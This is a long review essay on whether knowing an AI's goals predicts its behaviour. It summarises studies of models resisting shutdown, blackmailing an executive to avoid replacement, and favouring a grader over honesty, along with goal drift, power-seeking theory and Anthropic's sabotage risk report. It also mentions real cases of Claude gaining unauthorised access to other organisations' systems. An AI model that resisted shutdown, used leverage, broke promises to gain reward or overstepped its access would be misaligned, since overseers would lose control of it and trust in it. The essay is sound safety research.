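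In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind reinvestigated the test, mainly with Gemini 2.5 Pro. In their version, the model had to collect all the problems before submitting its answers. The notice arrived with the third problem, so a model that obeyed it could never submit anything. They ran each variant 1,000 times and counted a run as compliant only if the model immediately asked for the next problem.

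| Variant | Runs in which Gemini complied |
|---|---|
| Original instructions | 7% |
| Advance warning that the model must allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Instruction that shutdown comes before everything else, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, but the model will also be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Original instructions, with the shutdown request after the answers are in | 100% |

In the last three variants, o3 and o4-mini also complied in all of their 500 runs. The strict rule counted a run as non-compliant even if Gemini only submitted its answers early or looked at the script, so the 7 per cent figure doesn't mean that Gemini sabotaged the shutdown in the other 93 per cent.

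When Gemini failed to comply despite the advance warning, it wrote that it had to finish its task or save its progress. In 89 per cent of these runs it also wrote that the notice might be part of the challenge. One investigator compared the situation to an escape room in which a voice announces that taking the key will end the game early. Most players would assume they were supposed to find a way round this.

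Compliance with the clearer instructions doesn't rule out a wish to survive, because a model with that wish might still obey clear orders. The final variant is more informative because it contained no instruction to put shutdown first, and the model no longer needed to keep running to finish its task. If a survival drive caused resistance in even 1 per cent of such runs, the chance of 1,000 compliant runs in a row would be about 4 in 100,000. If it caused resistance once in 10,000 runs, the chance would be 90 per cent. The result is therefore consistent with only a very weak drive in this setting, unless the model held back because it suspected a test.

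In a follow-up that Palisade published at about the same time, clearer instructions reduced resistance but did not eliminate it. The Google DeepMind team tried Palisade's wording and found that it worked less well than its own. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) reports the later figures for thirteen models. The three most capable, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. An instruction to comply lowered this to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67 per cent of the time when told that shutdown applied even if it interrupted the task. Its resistance fell to 2 per cent only when the instruction gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction".

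Thorstad thinks these results are weak evidence that AI systems would resist shutdown in a catastrophe. They come from one harmless task, one model accounts for most of the remaining resistance, and the Google DeepMind instructions eliminated it. But Rajamanoharan and Nanda did not test Grok 4, so their explanation may not cover it. Ambiguity is a poor explanation for the 67 per cent rate, since the instruction directly addressed the conflict. Grok 4 may have had an unusually strong habit of finishing tasks or been bad at following instructions, and we cannot determine which from the rates alone.

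In the comments on *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, a reader objected that resisting shutdown to finish a task is exactly what people had been worried about. Almost any goal gives an agent a reason to prevent shutdown, because it can achieve almost no goal once it is switched off. This argument, known as instrumental convergence, applies even if the goal lasts for only one session. One of the investigators replied that the danger is much easier to manage if the goal comes from the prompt, because the prompt can also include an instruction to prioritize allowing shutdown. The reader doubted that developers could write such an instruction for every harmful shortcut an agent might discover.

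They largely agree about why the models resisted, but disagree about how well developers can control that resistance. Some forecasts don't depend on the motive. An agent with unfinished work and unclear priorities may disable its off switch whether it wants to survive or to finish the task. The two motives lead to different forecasts for an agent that has finished its work.

### Blackmail and its control condition

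Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* (2025) tested 16 models as email agents at fictional companies. In its best-known scenario, the model reads emails showing that an executive who plans to replace it is having an affair. Anthropic varied whether the model faced replacement and whether the company's plans conflicted with a goal in the model's instructions, such as serving American interests.

Under both pressures, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4o in 15 per cent and Llama 4 Maverick in none. Either pressure alone could also produce harmful behaviour. No model misbehaved with neither pressure, so the models were not just using compromising information whenever they found it. Most of them still blackmailed the executive when they had no assigned goal and the replacement shared their priorities. This looks more like self-preservation than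 any behaviour in the maths test did, but Anthropic was unsure how much of it came from a desire to survive, from bad reasoning about the company's interests, or from suspicion of the set-up.

Anthropic had also closed off the alternatives. Colleagues had already failed to change the executive's mind, and the board was out of reach. The rates therefore show what models did when blackmail seemed to be the only way to succeed, but give little evidence of how often models would seek out blackmail.

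A low rate of harmful actions can be just as hard to interpret. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, gave Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct the same 94 conflicts between protecting its goal and avoiding harm in three simulated mailboxes. When the relevant emails were open and the prompt identified the harmful action as the only way to save the goal, the model took it in 45 per cent of runs. The rate fell to 25 per cent when the model had to work out the action for itself, and to 2.8 per cent when it also had to find the emails. The 2.8 per cent rate is weak evidence of scruples, because in 84 per cent of those runs the model neither took the harmful action nor declined it. In the remaining 16 per cent, it chose harm about 18 per cent of the time.

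### Apes, actors and dogs

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on AI agents that misbehave in tests with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. One chimpanzee, Washoe, learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. Researchers collected such anecdotes without asking how often apt combinations would occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded and counted the signs made by his own chimpanzee, Nim. He found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim, and that Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs repeatedly asking for an orange.

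Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, see similar faults in research on "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that developers did not intend. One fault is reliance on anecdotes. In a famous story, GPT-4 deceived a worker on the website TaskRabbit into solving a puzzle meant to keep out bots, but a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and did the browsing. Another fault is the lack of control conditions. A model instructed both to finish a task and to shut down may be expected to waver, as it would if it had reasons to recommend two different desserts. They also think that researchers have no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and that words such as "pretending" assume too much. A model that plays a role convincingly does not necessarily have the motives that go with it, just as an actor who plays a gangster is not necessarily violent offstage.

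The demand for controls seems right, and the final variant of the maths test shows how useful a control can be. The comparison with actors is less reassuring when an agent has real tools. If a model plays a blackmailer while it controls a real email account, the executive still gets the threat. The role-play explanation matters because it changes when we should expect the model to make such a threat again.

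*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, a late 2025 analysis that Nanda co-wrote, explains why a motive can be hard to establish even with controls. It describes a dog that whines at the door as if it needs the toilet, then goes out and plays. The dog may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may have learned that whining gets the door opened. If it keeps whining when the owner is obviously sceptical, habit is the more likely explanation.

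According to the analysis, beliefs and intentions are harder to attribute to language models than to animals, partly because prompts so easily alter a model's beliefs. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it maintained this so firmly that they think it may have believed it, in which case it wasn't lying. When a prompt cast Gemini as a guard hiding a security breach from the president, it lied, but it also described its posture and voice as if writing fiction. In scenarios like this, it usually dropped the part when asked. The two prompts look similar, and labelling both responses as deception could be wrong in both cases.

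A model's written reasoning helps identify its motives, and the analysis treats it as a reasonable source of labels for current models. But a deception detector tested only on deception that models wrote down in their reasoning might miss deception they left out of it.

An agent's motives are still worth investigating despite these difficulties. Agents have also misbehaved outside simulations. In 2026 Anthropic reported four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. If a model is one day caught weakening the code that monitors it, developers will have to decide whether it was confused or scheming, and they may under-react if nobody can tell. Summerfield and colleagues themselves want better experiments because they take the risks seriously. Language models also have an advantage over chimpanzees as experimental subjects, because researchers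 can put the same model in the same situation a thousand times, changing one sentence, and it won't remember the earlier attempts.

### Giving other explanations a chance

*How to design environments for understanding model motives* (2026), by Gerson Kroiz and Aditya Singh, tests an apparent case of self-preservation. Kroiz and Singh told DeepSeek R1 that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50 per cent on some easy arithmetic. It scored 50 per cent or less in 60.5 per cent of runs, as if it were trying to be deployed. But in its reasoning, R1 often quoted a line about wanting to determine whether it could be deployed, and interpreted the line as a request for a low score. When Kroiz and Singh removed the line and made other changes to clarify what the user wanted, the rate of low scores fell to 4.2 per cent, close to the model's ordinary rate of failure. The rate for o3 fell from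 31.6 per cent to zero, though they are less sure about o3 because they couldn't read its full reasoning.

The experiment has a possible confound, because the change that produced these figures also moved the rule about deployment into a log at the end of a file, where the models may have paid less attention to it. In their companion study, *Why did my model do that?*, Kroiz and Singh acknowledge that it can be hard to know what a change to a prompt has changed. Rajamanoharan and Nanda advised both studies, so these findings are not fully independent of the shutdown reinvestigation.

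The companion study describes a case with several motives. Kimi K2.5 had to improve an email asking investors for money, and found a legal document revealing that the company's main client used the company's product to watch an ethnic minority. The model disclosed this in the email in 65 per cent of runs. The rate fell to zero when the document's contents were replaced with something mundane, to 35 per cent when only the ethically troubling content was removed, and to about 3 per cent when several other concerns were removed as well. If public accountability had been the model's main motive, it should have been especially likely to tell a reporter or a regulator. It told a reporter in 29 per cent of runs and a regulator in 23 per cent, compared with 88 per cent when the email went to the company's board.

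These studies support the general rule that a test result is evidence for a motive only if the alternative explanations predicted a different result. As with the walker who might have been going to B or C, we can't tell a wish to survive from a wish to finish the task if both predict the same rate of resistance, however many runs we do and however high the agent's goal-directedness score is.

Sometimes researchers can't find a fair test of a model's motives. Nobody knows a model's true motives, so *Model Incrimination* (2026) looks for agreement between independent experiments. It found that Kimi K2 Thinking takes shortcuts because it tends to prefer less effort. It found no sign that the model believed it was going against the user's wishes, but could not confidently rule this out.

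### Teaching two copies opposite beliefs

The most thorough use of this approach concerns reward-seeking, which means acting on beliefs about what the grader rewards. The grader is the automatic process that scores a model's outputs in training. The grader usually rewards what developers intend, and when it does, a model that seeks reward behaves identically to one that does what its developers intend.

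Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, made the grader's preferences conflict with the users'. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. The first copy's documents described a grader that prefers one style of computer code and users who prefer another, and the second copy's documents swapped those preferences. They used training documents because models that read the grader's preferences in a prompt sometimes recognised the test and chose whatever would look good. The documents described only what each party wanted, never how AI systems behave, so the models had no behaviour to imitate.

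Both copies then did the same programming tasks. If R₁ is how often a style appears when the grader prefers it, and R₂ is how often it appears when the other party prefers it, the measure is

gap = ln[R₁ / (1 − R₁)] − ln[R₂ / (1 − R₂)].

A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The swap matters because earlier trials described only one party's preference. Models often inferred that everyone else wanted the same thing, so a model that adopted the grader's style might have been trying to please users.

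To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party each time.

They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run that included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions generally sided more with the grader. The gaps between other pairs, such as users and leadership, changed comparatively little, so the later versions had not just become more suggestible.

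In one test, the model had promised a supervisor that it would be honest, but it could finish its task only by breaking that promise.

| Version of o3 | Promises broken when the grader rewards finishing and leadership wants honesty | Promises broken when the preferences are swapped | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

If the late model had been following its developers' wishes, it would have kept its promise in the first condition and broken it in the second, but it mostly did the opposite. A simple habit of finishing tasks would have produced similar rates in both conditions. The test could have supported either explanation but contradicted both, so it is much better evidence of a motive than the 87 per cent figure alone.

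However, the extra training on either set of documents pushed the early version's rate well below its original level, probably because the documents drew attention to honesty. Some other difference between the documents could also have favoured one party. The upward trend was stronger on some tasks than on others, and the results come from programming, where a model has often encountered graders. They don't describe the public version of o3, which had safety training.

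The method also can't show whether a model values the grader's approval for its own sake or uses it to protect some other goal. Both kinds of model would follow the grader in this experiment, but they might behave very differently once no grader could affect them.

### Which motives training spreads

Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to increase with further reinforcement learning, because following the grader's preferences scores well in many environments.

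*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies how a model's traits spread during training, using the Price equation, which biologists use to track evolution. In its simplest form,

change in a trait's average level = covariance of the trait with success / average success.

Suppose that in half of its attempts, a model tries to guess what the grader checks. It succeeds at the task in 70 per cent of those attempts and 50 per cent of the others. The covariance between guessing and success is 0.05, and the average success rate is 0.6. If training reinforces attempts in proportion to their success, the share of attempts that involve guessing rises by 0.05/0.6, from 50 to about 58 per cent, even if nobody meant to reward guessing. In a small simulation, traits that correlated positively with reward became more common, and those that correlated negatively became rarer.

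More varied training should favour strategies that work in many environments, such as reward-seeking. Suppose a trick raises success by 40 percentage points in one environment and does nothing elsewhere, while guessing what the grader checks adds 10 points everywhere. Training only in the first environment favours the trick. Spreading the same amount of training equally over ten environments favours guessing, because the trick then adds only 4 points on average while guessing still adds 10.

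The rise in reward-seeking that Højmark and colleagues measured in o3 is consistent with this prediction, but a single training run can't isolate the effect of task variety. A direct test would be to train copies of one model on narrower and broader sets of tasks, using the same amount of compute, and compare how strongly each copy favors what its grader rewards.

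## If the goal were known, what about the end state would still be uncertain?

Researchers who knew exactly what an agent was trying to achieve could still be wrong about where it would end up. The agent might fail in untested conditions, its goal might change along the way, or other agents might stop it. Even if it succeeded, its goal would determine only some features of the result.

### What the goal leaves out

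A spectator who knows that Kasparov will win doesn't know how many pieces he will have left or where the losing king will stand. These details hardly matter in chess, because no winning position harms anyone more than another. In other tasks, details outside the goal can matter a great deal. An agent that finishes a programming job may also have deleted a colleague's files, and we can't tell whether it deleted them just from knowing that its goal was to finish the job.

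Strong optimisation can make these features more extreme. Suppose the airport is 20 miles away and the driver wants to get there as fast as possible. The trip takes 30 minutes at 40 miles per hour, 15 at 80, and 7.5 at 160. Each doubling of speed saves half as much time as the last but quadruples the energy of a crash. A driver who cares only about time will keep speeding up until the car reaches its top speed. The goal of arriving before the gate closes is safer, because a driver who is sure to be on time gains nothing by going faster.

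Suppose an agent chooses from a list of plans that vary in how well they achieve the goal and in how safe they are for bystanders. Both qualities follow a bell curve, and better plans tend to be less safe, with a correlation of −0.5. If the agent picks the plan that best achieves the goal out of 10, that plan will on average be 1.5 standard deviations above the mean for the goal and 0.8 below it for safety. Out of a million, it will be 4.9 above and 2.4 below. If the two qualities were unrelated, the chosen plan would be of average safety however many plans the agent considered. More search therefore harms a feature the goal doesn't mention only when that feature conflicts with the goal. Such conflicts are common, since time, money and materials spent on the goal are not available for anything else.

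In 2019, the computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligent system that is asked to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives every living person tumours so that it can test more drugs at once. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, replies that a system which understands language need not take its instructions so literally. When Thorstad put the idea to GPT-4o, the model refused, saying it would aim to save lives without causing unnecessary harm. This is some evidence that the model's goal covers more than the words of the request. But the model was only describing what it would do, and rejecting an outrageous side effect that someone has just named is easier than avoiding an obscure one that nobody has thought of.

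### A superhuman player with a blind spot

An agent with a known goal and an excellent record can still fail. In Go, two players place stones on a board to surround territory and capture each other's stones. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022, was far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained other programs solely to beat it. These attackers played against a fixed copy of KataGo and could use its neural network to see how it would respond, but they made only legal moves.

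One attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. This attacker won 99.9 per cent of games against a version of KataGo that chose moves without searching ahead. A simple rule against premature passing stopped the attack completely. The researchers then trained a second attacker, which led KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. It won 97 per cent of games when KataGo used 4,096 steps of search per move, which is more than enough for superhuman play. At 10 million steps, which could take over an hour per move, the attacker still won 72 per cent of 50 games. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99 per cent until shortly before it lost the ring, often until the move before.

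The attackers were not good at Go, and human amateurs could beat them. Chess-style Elo ratings can't represent this, because a player who scores 97 per cent against KataGo should be rated about 600 points above it and should easily beat any amateur. A Go expert on the team also learned the ring attack by studying the games, and then won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help.

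In December 2022, KataGo's developers began including ring positions in a small share of its practice games. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but after Wang and colleagues trained it further, it won 47 per cent of games against the improved program. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested this defence and two others.

| Defence | Effect on earlier attacks | Results of new attacks |
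|---|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions | The original attacker won none of 50 games | One attacker won 91% of games against the December 2023 version, and another won 56% against the May 2024 version |
| Nine rounds of training an attacker, then training KataGo to resist it | The final version usually beat all the earlier attackers | One attacker won 81% of games, and another won 42% when KataGo searched much further |
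| A different kind of neural network | The network was new, so there were no earlier attacks on it | Ring attacks still worked |

The defences did make KataGo harder to beat. The attacker with the 56 per cent win rate played an opponent using 65,536 steps of search, while the original attacker had won more often against even more search. Yet one of the new attackers needed less than 5 per cent of the computing power used to train the version it defeated. Tseng and colleagues point out that novices easily learn to defend against the ring attack, while the programs kept losing to slightly different rings.

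In all these games, KataGo's aim was clear, but its competence had a gap. Its results against strong professionals couldn't reveal this weakness because professionals don't play the way the attackers did. A forecaster therefore needs to know whether anyone will look for an agent's weaknesses. A program may keep winning for years against ordinary opponents, but if it guards a bank account, people are likely to search for ways to defeat it.

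### Goals that change along the way

The airport argument assumes that the driver wants to reach the airport throughout the drive. The driver can correct a wrong turn, but if they change destination, they will correct every mistake towards the new one.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured this kind of change, called goal drift, in four language models acting as portfolio managers. The prompt told each model either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Over 30 simulated quarters, the model then received emails and news articles that favoured the other goal, although nobody instructed it to switch. The drift score was

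drift = share of budget invested in line with the goal without pressure − share with pressure,

or zero if the pressure made no difference or had the opposite effect. A fall from 80 to 60 per cent, for instance, gives a score of 0.2.

When the prompt only stated the goal, average drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for models told to maximise profits and from 0.25 to 0.37 for models told to minimise emissions. A model that scored 0.93 invested at most 7 per cent of its budget in line with its goal. Drift fell significantly in every model when the prompt also called the stated goal its "one and only goal" and told it to ignore the other goal.

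Some of this drift may have come from a reasonable interpretation of the job. The emails came from the fund's own staff and stakeholders, and a human manager might also conclude from them that the employer's priorities had changed. That would explain why a firmer prompt helped, as it did in the shutdown tests. But a forecaster who had read the prompt and predicted profitable investments would still have been wrong.

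In another test, the models had to pursue a temporary goal, such as making money to pay for later work on emissions, before returning to the main one. They drifted more when the temporary phase lasted longer. Arike and colleagues link this to a tendency to repeat earlier patterns, which grows as the record of past actions gets longer. An agent could therefore start treating a means as an end without anyone arguing for the change.

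Newer models resist direct pressure much better. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), recent models that had to maximise profits in a similar simulation mostly did so despite the pressure. But when they took over from a weaker model that had already drifted from that goal, they often continued in the same direction. When a task passes from one agent to another, a forecast of the outcome may therefore depend on the least reliable agent in the chain.

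An agent that is good at everything it tries can still be hard to predict if its goal keeps changing. The essay *Two Tales of AI Takeover* compares this to an ant with a parasite that makes it climb a blade of grass every night, where a grazing animal may eat it. At other times the ant looks for food. An observer who assumes that the ant is always trying to survive will fail to predict the climb. Someone who knows about the parasite can predict both kinds of behaviour, so a changing goal is less of a problem if the forecaster knows what changes it.

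### Several agents at once

When several agents act on the same situation, knowing their goals completely may not be enough to predict the result. Suppose two purchasing agents bid for a machine that is worth £100,000 to one firm and £90,000 to the other. Each agent wants to make its firm as much money as possible. In an auction with rising bids, the first firm gets the machine for about £90,000. But if the first firm can raise only £50,000, the second gets it for about £50,000.

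The outcome depends on the rules as much as on the money. If the agents can secretly agree that only one of them will bid, the machine sells for almost nothing. If the loser also has to pay its last bid, they may together spend more than the machine is worth, because an agent about to lose £60,000 and get nothing has a reason to bid a little more, and so does its rival. The agents want the same things in all four cases, but who gets the machine and what they pay differ.

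A forecaster who knows the rules may still be able to predict a lot. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who expected economic reasoning to predict some of what competing superintelligent agents would do. The KataGo matches show one limit to this approach. The attacker beats KataGo, and amateurs beat the attacker, so no single measure of strength could predict the result of every match.

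One agent can succeed without leaving others worse off. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) describes friends ordering a pizza who all like the same toppings and would accept anything one of them suggested. Each has complete power over the pizza, and nobody has lost any. If they wanted different toppings and refused to give way, one could gain power only by taking it from the others. To predict whether a powerful agent will leave others worse off, we therefore need to know what the others want and how they will respond.

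### What many goals have in common

Some forecasts need very little knowledge of an agent's goal. Steve Omohundro in 2008 and Bostrom in 2012 argued that certain things help with almost any goal. Bostrom's list includes survival, keeping one's present goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) quotes Russell's summary of this argument, known as instrumental convergence: "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". If the argument is right, we could predict that a capable agent will probably still be running at the end and have plenty of resources, even if its goal mentions neither.

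Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a mathematical version. They define the power of a state s as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)].

V*(s) is the highest total discounted reward the agent can get starting from s, R(s) is the reward for s, γ is the discount factor, and E is the average over reward functions. Subtracting R(s) excludes the reward for the state the agent is already in. If the reward of each state is a random number between 0 and 1, a state where the agent is shut down forever has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. A state where the agent can either stay forever or move to a neighbouring state and stay there has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

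The theorem is about what is best for "most" reward functions, where "most" is counted over all the ways of reassigning any given function's rewards to different states. For example, suppose an agent must end up in one of three rooms or be shut down, and cares only about where it ends up. Four different rewards can be assigned to these four end states in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the highest reward in six, so avoiding shutdown is best in the other 18. With 999 rooms, avoiding shutdown would be best in 99.9 per cent of cases.

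More generally, suppose the options after one action include a copy of all the options after another. Under some further conditions on the environment, the first action is then optimal for at least as many of the reassignments as the second. The theorem assumes a perfect policy, a finite number of states, and an environment regular enough to contain such copies. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* reports that later work extended the results to some imperfect policies and to agents with learned goals.

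Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. They acknowledge that they don't yet understand when seeking power takes power away from other agents. Their reasoning can also point to harmless behaviour. For example, they suggest that an agent crossing a room will tend not to break a vase straight away, because breaking it leaves the agent with fewer options.

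### Useful to have, but worth pursuing?

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow objects that something can be useful to have without being worth the effort of getting. A billion pounds would help most people achieve their aims, but few try to become billionaires. An agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would be foolish to stop and gather resources on the way.

Gallow asked what a perfectly rational agent would do if we knew nothing about its desires and treated them as random. In a single choice between two acts, the agent is equally likely to prefer either one, even if one brings money or saves its life, because for every set of desires that favours one act, an equally probable set favours the other. With more options, or a series of choices, Gallow found three biases: towards acts that leave less to chance, towards keeping present desires, and towards acts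 that allow more choices later.

The third bias is consistent with Turner and colleagues' work, but Gallow shows that it isn't the same as a bias towards survival. Suppose an agent can either leave safely or play a round of Russian roulette, with a one in six chance of dying. If it survives, it gets the same choice again, up to ten rounds. It has eleven plans, from leaving at once to playing all ten rounds, and only the first avoids the game. If it is equally likely to adopt each plan, it has a 91 per cent chance of playing at least once and only a 47 per cent chance of surviving.

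Gallow also stresses that an outcome can be more likely than another and still be unlikely. People who pick a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't say either. Even the bias towards keeping one's goals is disputed. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that an agent can pursue its goals rationally without preserving them. The language models in the trading simulation did little to protect their goals.

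Tarsney gives the best reply in defense of the original argument, proving that if one position offers every prospect a second does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first. If the first position also lets the agent improve on the second in every direction, any agent that prefers some outcomes to others will choose it and accept some risk or sacrifice to get it.

But Tarsney also proves that we often can't say which of two positions gives an agent more power. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. In the second, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 25 per cent, with the other nine sharing the remainder equally. An agent that is happy with every outcome except one prefers the first position, because it is certain to be satisfied there and has only a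 92 per cent chance in the second. An agent that is happy with only one outcome prefers the second, where its chance is 25 per cent instead of 11.

Tarsney argues that near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome, would tempt most agents unless they already had excellent prospects or gaining it had very serious drawbacks. The argument therefore supports stronger predictions about an agent with a good chance of taking control of everything than about one surrounded by others of similar strength. A defender might say that a superintelligent agent could acquire resources with few drawbacks, but Gallow replies that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so this claim assumes something about the agent's desires.

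Thorstad challenges the method of counting end states. Suppose we replace shutdown in the example with 997 connected states where the agent counts sheep and can never leave. The three rooms are then three of 1,000 end states, so by the same reasoning we should expect the agent to choose the sheep 99.7 per cent of the time. If we object that the agent would see all the sheep-counting states as much the same, then the number of states wasn't a good guide to whether it would avoid shutdown either. Thorstad adds that an agent pursues the rewards it has, not those it might have been assigned.

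Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this. They accept that some assignments are more likely than others because developers try to choose good reward functions, but warn that it may be hard to find reward functions that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. How hard this is depends on how training shapes goals, which we can't learn by counting reward functions.

If we know the goal, we can ask directly whether more resources would help enough to be worth acquiring, without needing to count. They wouldn't for the milk delivery, but they might always help an agent that wants to calculate as many digits of pi as possible, because there are always more digits to calculate. A goal without an upper limit is a reason to expect an agent to want more resources, just as it was a reason to expect the driver to keep speeding up.

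### What smarter agents make unpredictable

Yampolskiy gives a proof by contradiction that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the actions of a smarter-than-human system, even if they know its final goals. If a person could accurately predict the system's decisions, they could make the same decisions and would be just as intelligent, but the system is by definition smarter than any person.

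Like Vinge's principle, this argument is about predicting actions. Yampolskiy accepts that people may predict an overall outcome with some statistical confidence, and notes that Deep Blue's developers knew it would try to win. The proof is also compatible with predicting some of the actions. For example, a beginner can correctly predict that a champion will recapture a queen without being able to play like a champion.

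We can sometimes rule out a whole class of harm without predicting every action, so unpredictability alone doesn't establish Yampolskiy's conclusion that completely safe AI will never be possible. In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) describes a novice who can't imagine everything a chess program might do on the board, but knows that it won't reach out and knock the board over. This prediction depends on the novice being right about what the program is able to do. A similar prediction would fail for the noughts-and-crosses program Yudkowsky also imagines, which turns its circuits into a radio and pays a bystander to punch its opponent.

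Yampolskiy's argument is a bigger problem for predicting side effects, because these depend on the agent's actions. Yudkowsky points out that people in the eleventh century would not have recognised a sketch of an air conditioner as a good way to cool a house, because they didn't know the physics behind it. If they had known that its inventor was competent and wanted a cool house, they could have predicted the cool house, but not the hot air blowing into the street or the demand for electricity.

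| Feature of the end state | Does a known goal settle it? | What else a forecaster needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the agent achieves its goal in familiar conditions | Usually, if the agent is competent | Whether the goal is reachable and the agent's beliefs are accurate enough |
| Whether it succeeds when someone is looking for its weaknesses | No | How it performs against opponents trained to beat it |
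| Whether it succeeds at the end of a long task | Only if the goal stays the same | What could change the goal, including records left by other agents |
| Who succeeds when several agents want different things | No | Their resources, the rules, and how they respond to each other |
| Side effects that the goal doesn't mention | No | Which actions are possible, and whether avoiding the harm would hinder the goal |
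| Whether the agent is still running and has gained resources | Sometimes | How much these would help with the goal, and what they would cost |
| The exact final arrangement, such as the position of the chess pieces | No, unless the goal specifies it | The agent's actual steps, which may be impossible to predict |

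## Can a safety case rest on a claim about a model's goals?

A developer may be able to argue that a model is safe by showing that it won't try to cause a disaster, without predicting every feature of the outcome. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published several risk assessments that depend partly on claims of this kind. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has reviewed some of these assessments in detail.

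### A good goal, or no dangerous one

A developer can argue that a model has a good goal and will therefore produce good results. A more modest argument is that the model has no dangerous goal and therefore won't set out to cause a catastrophe.

The good-goal argument depends on all four premises of the airport forecast. The hospital AI's goal was for its patients to recover, but it gave everyone the wrong treatment because its world model was wrong. The goal must also cover everything people care about, or an AI may achieve it in a way that harms something the goal leaves out.

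The no-dangerous-goal argument doesn't require the model to be competent or to have accurate beliefs. An AI with no wish to harm patients won't plot to poison them, even if it is a bad doctor. But the developer has to rule out every dangerous goal in every situation where people will use the model, and show that the catastrophe in question could happen only if the model had such a goal.

| | Good-goal argument | No-dangerous-goal argument |
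|---|---|---|
| What the developer must know about the goal | What it is | That it isn't any of the dangerous ones |
| Competence, accurate beliefs and a reachable goal | Needed | Not needed |
| Harms the argument doesn't cover | Side effects that the goal doesn't mention | Accidents, misuse by people, and harm done in pursuit of a harmless goal |

As with the airport forecast, a developer who is 95 per cent sure of each of the good-goal argument's four premises can be only about 81 per cent sure of all four (0.95⁴) if the premises are independent. If they are not independent, the figure could be anywhere from 80 per cent, if no two premises ever fail together, to 95 per cent, if all four always fail together. To be 99.9 per cent sure of four independent premises, the developer would need to be about 99.975 per cent sure of each, and it is hard to see how anyone could be that sure of a language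 model's goals.

The remaining 19 per cent is the chance that at least one premise is false, not the chance of a disaster, because a model may do no harm even when the argument for its safety is unsound.

### Where goals fit among safety arguments

In 2024, Joshua Clymer and colleagues divided safety arguments into four kinds. A developer can argue that a system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls around it would prevent one, that it is trustworthy enough not to cause one even though it could, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe. The same year, Mikita Balesni and colleagues focused on scheming. Their main arguments were that a system can't scheme, that it can't do enough harm by scheming, and that controls would hold even if it tried. They treated evidence that a system shares its developers' aims as additional support.

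Both arguments about goals are arguments from trustworthiness. Part of their appeal is that they might still hold as models become more capable, because a harmless goal could stay harmless. An argument from inability stops working once models become capable enough, and controls have to improve as the models do.

Goals are harder to check than abilities or controls, though. A developer can test an ability by telling the model to do its best, and can test a control by attacking it, but neither method shows what the model would do without being asked.

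### The 2025 pilot

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, assessed the risk that Claude Opus 4 would act on its own in ways that contributed significantly to a later catastrophe. They judged this "sabotage risk" to be very low but not completely negligible. They were "moderately confident" that Opus 4 had no consistent, coherent dangerous goals, and that it couldn't reliably carry out complex sabotage without being detected. They didn't think these general points were enough, so they also examined the most plausible routes to a catastrophe one by one.

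Bowman and colleagues avoided calling the document a safety case because they were describing the risk as they saw it, not arguing that it was below a level fixed in advance. This is more candid, but it gives the reader no standard for judging whether the evidence was good enough.

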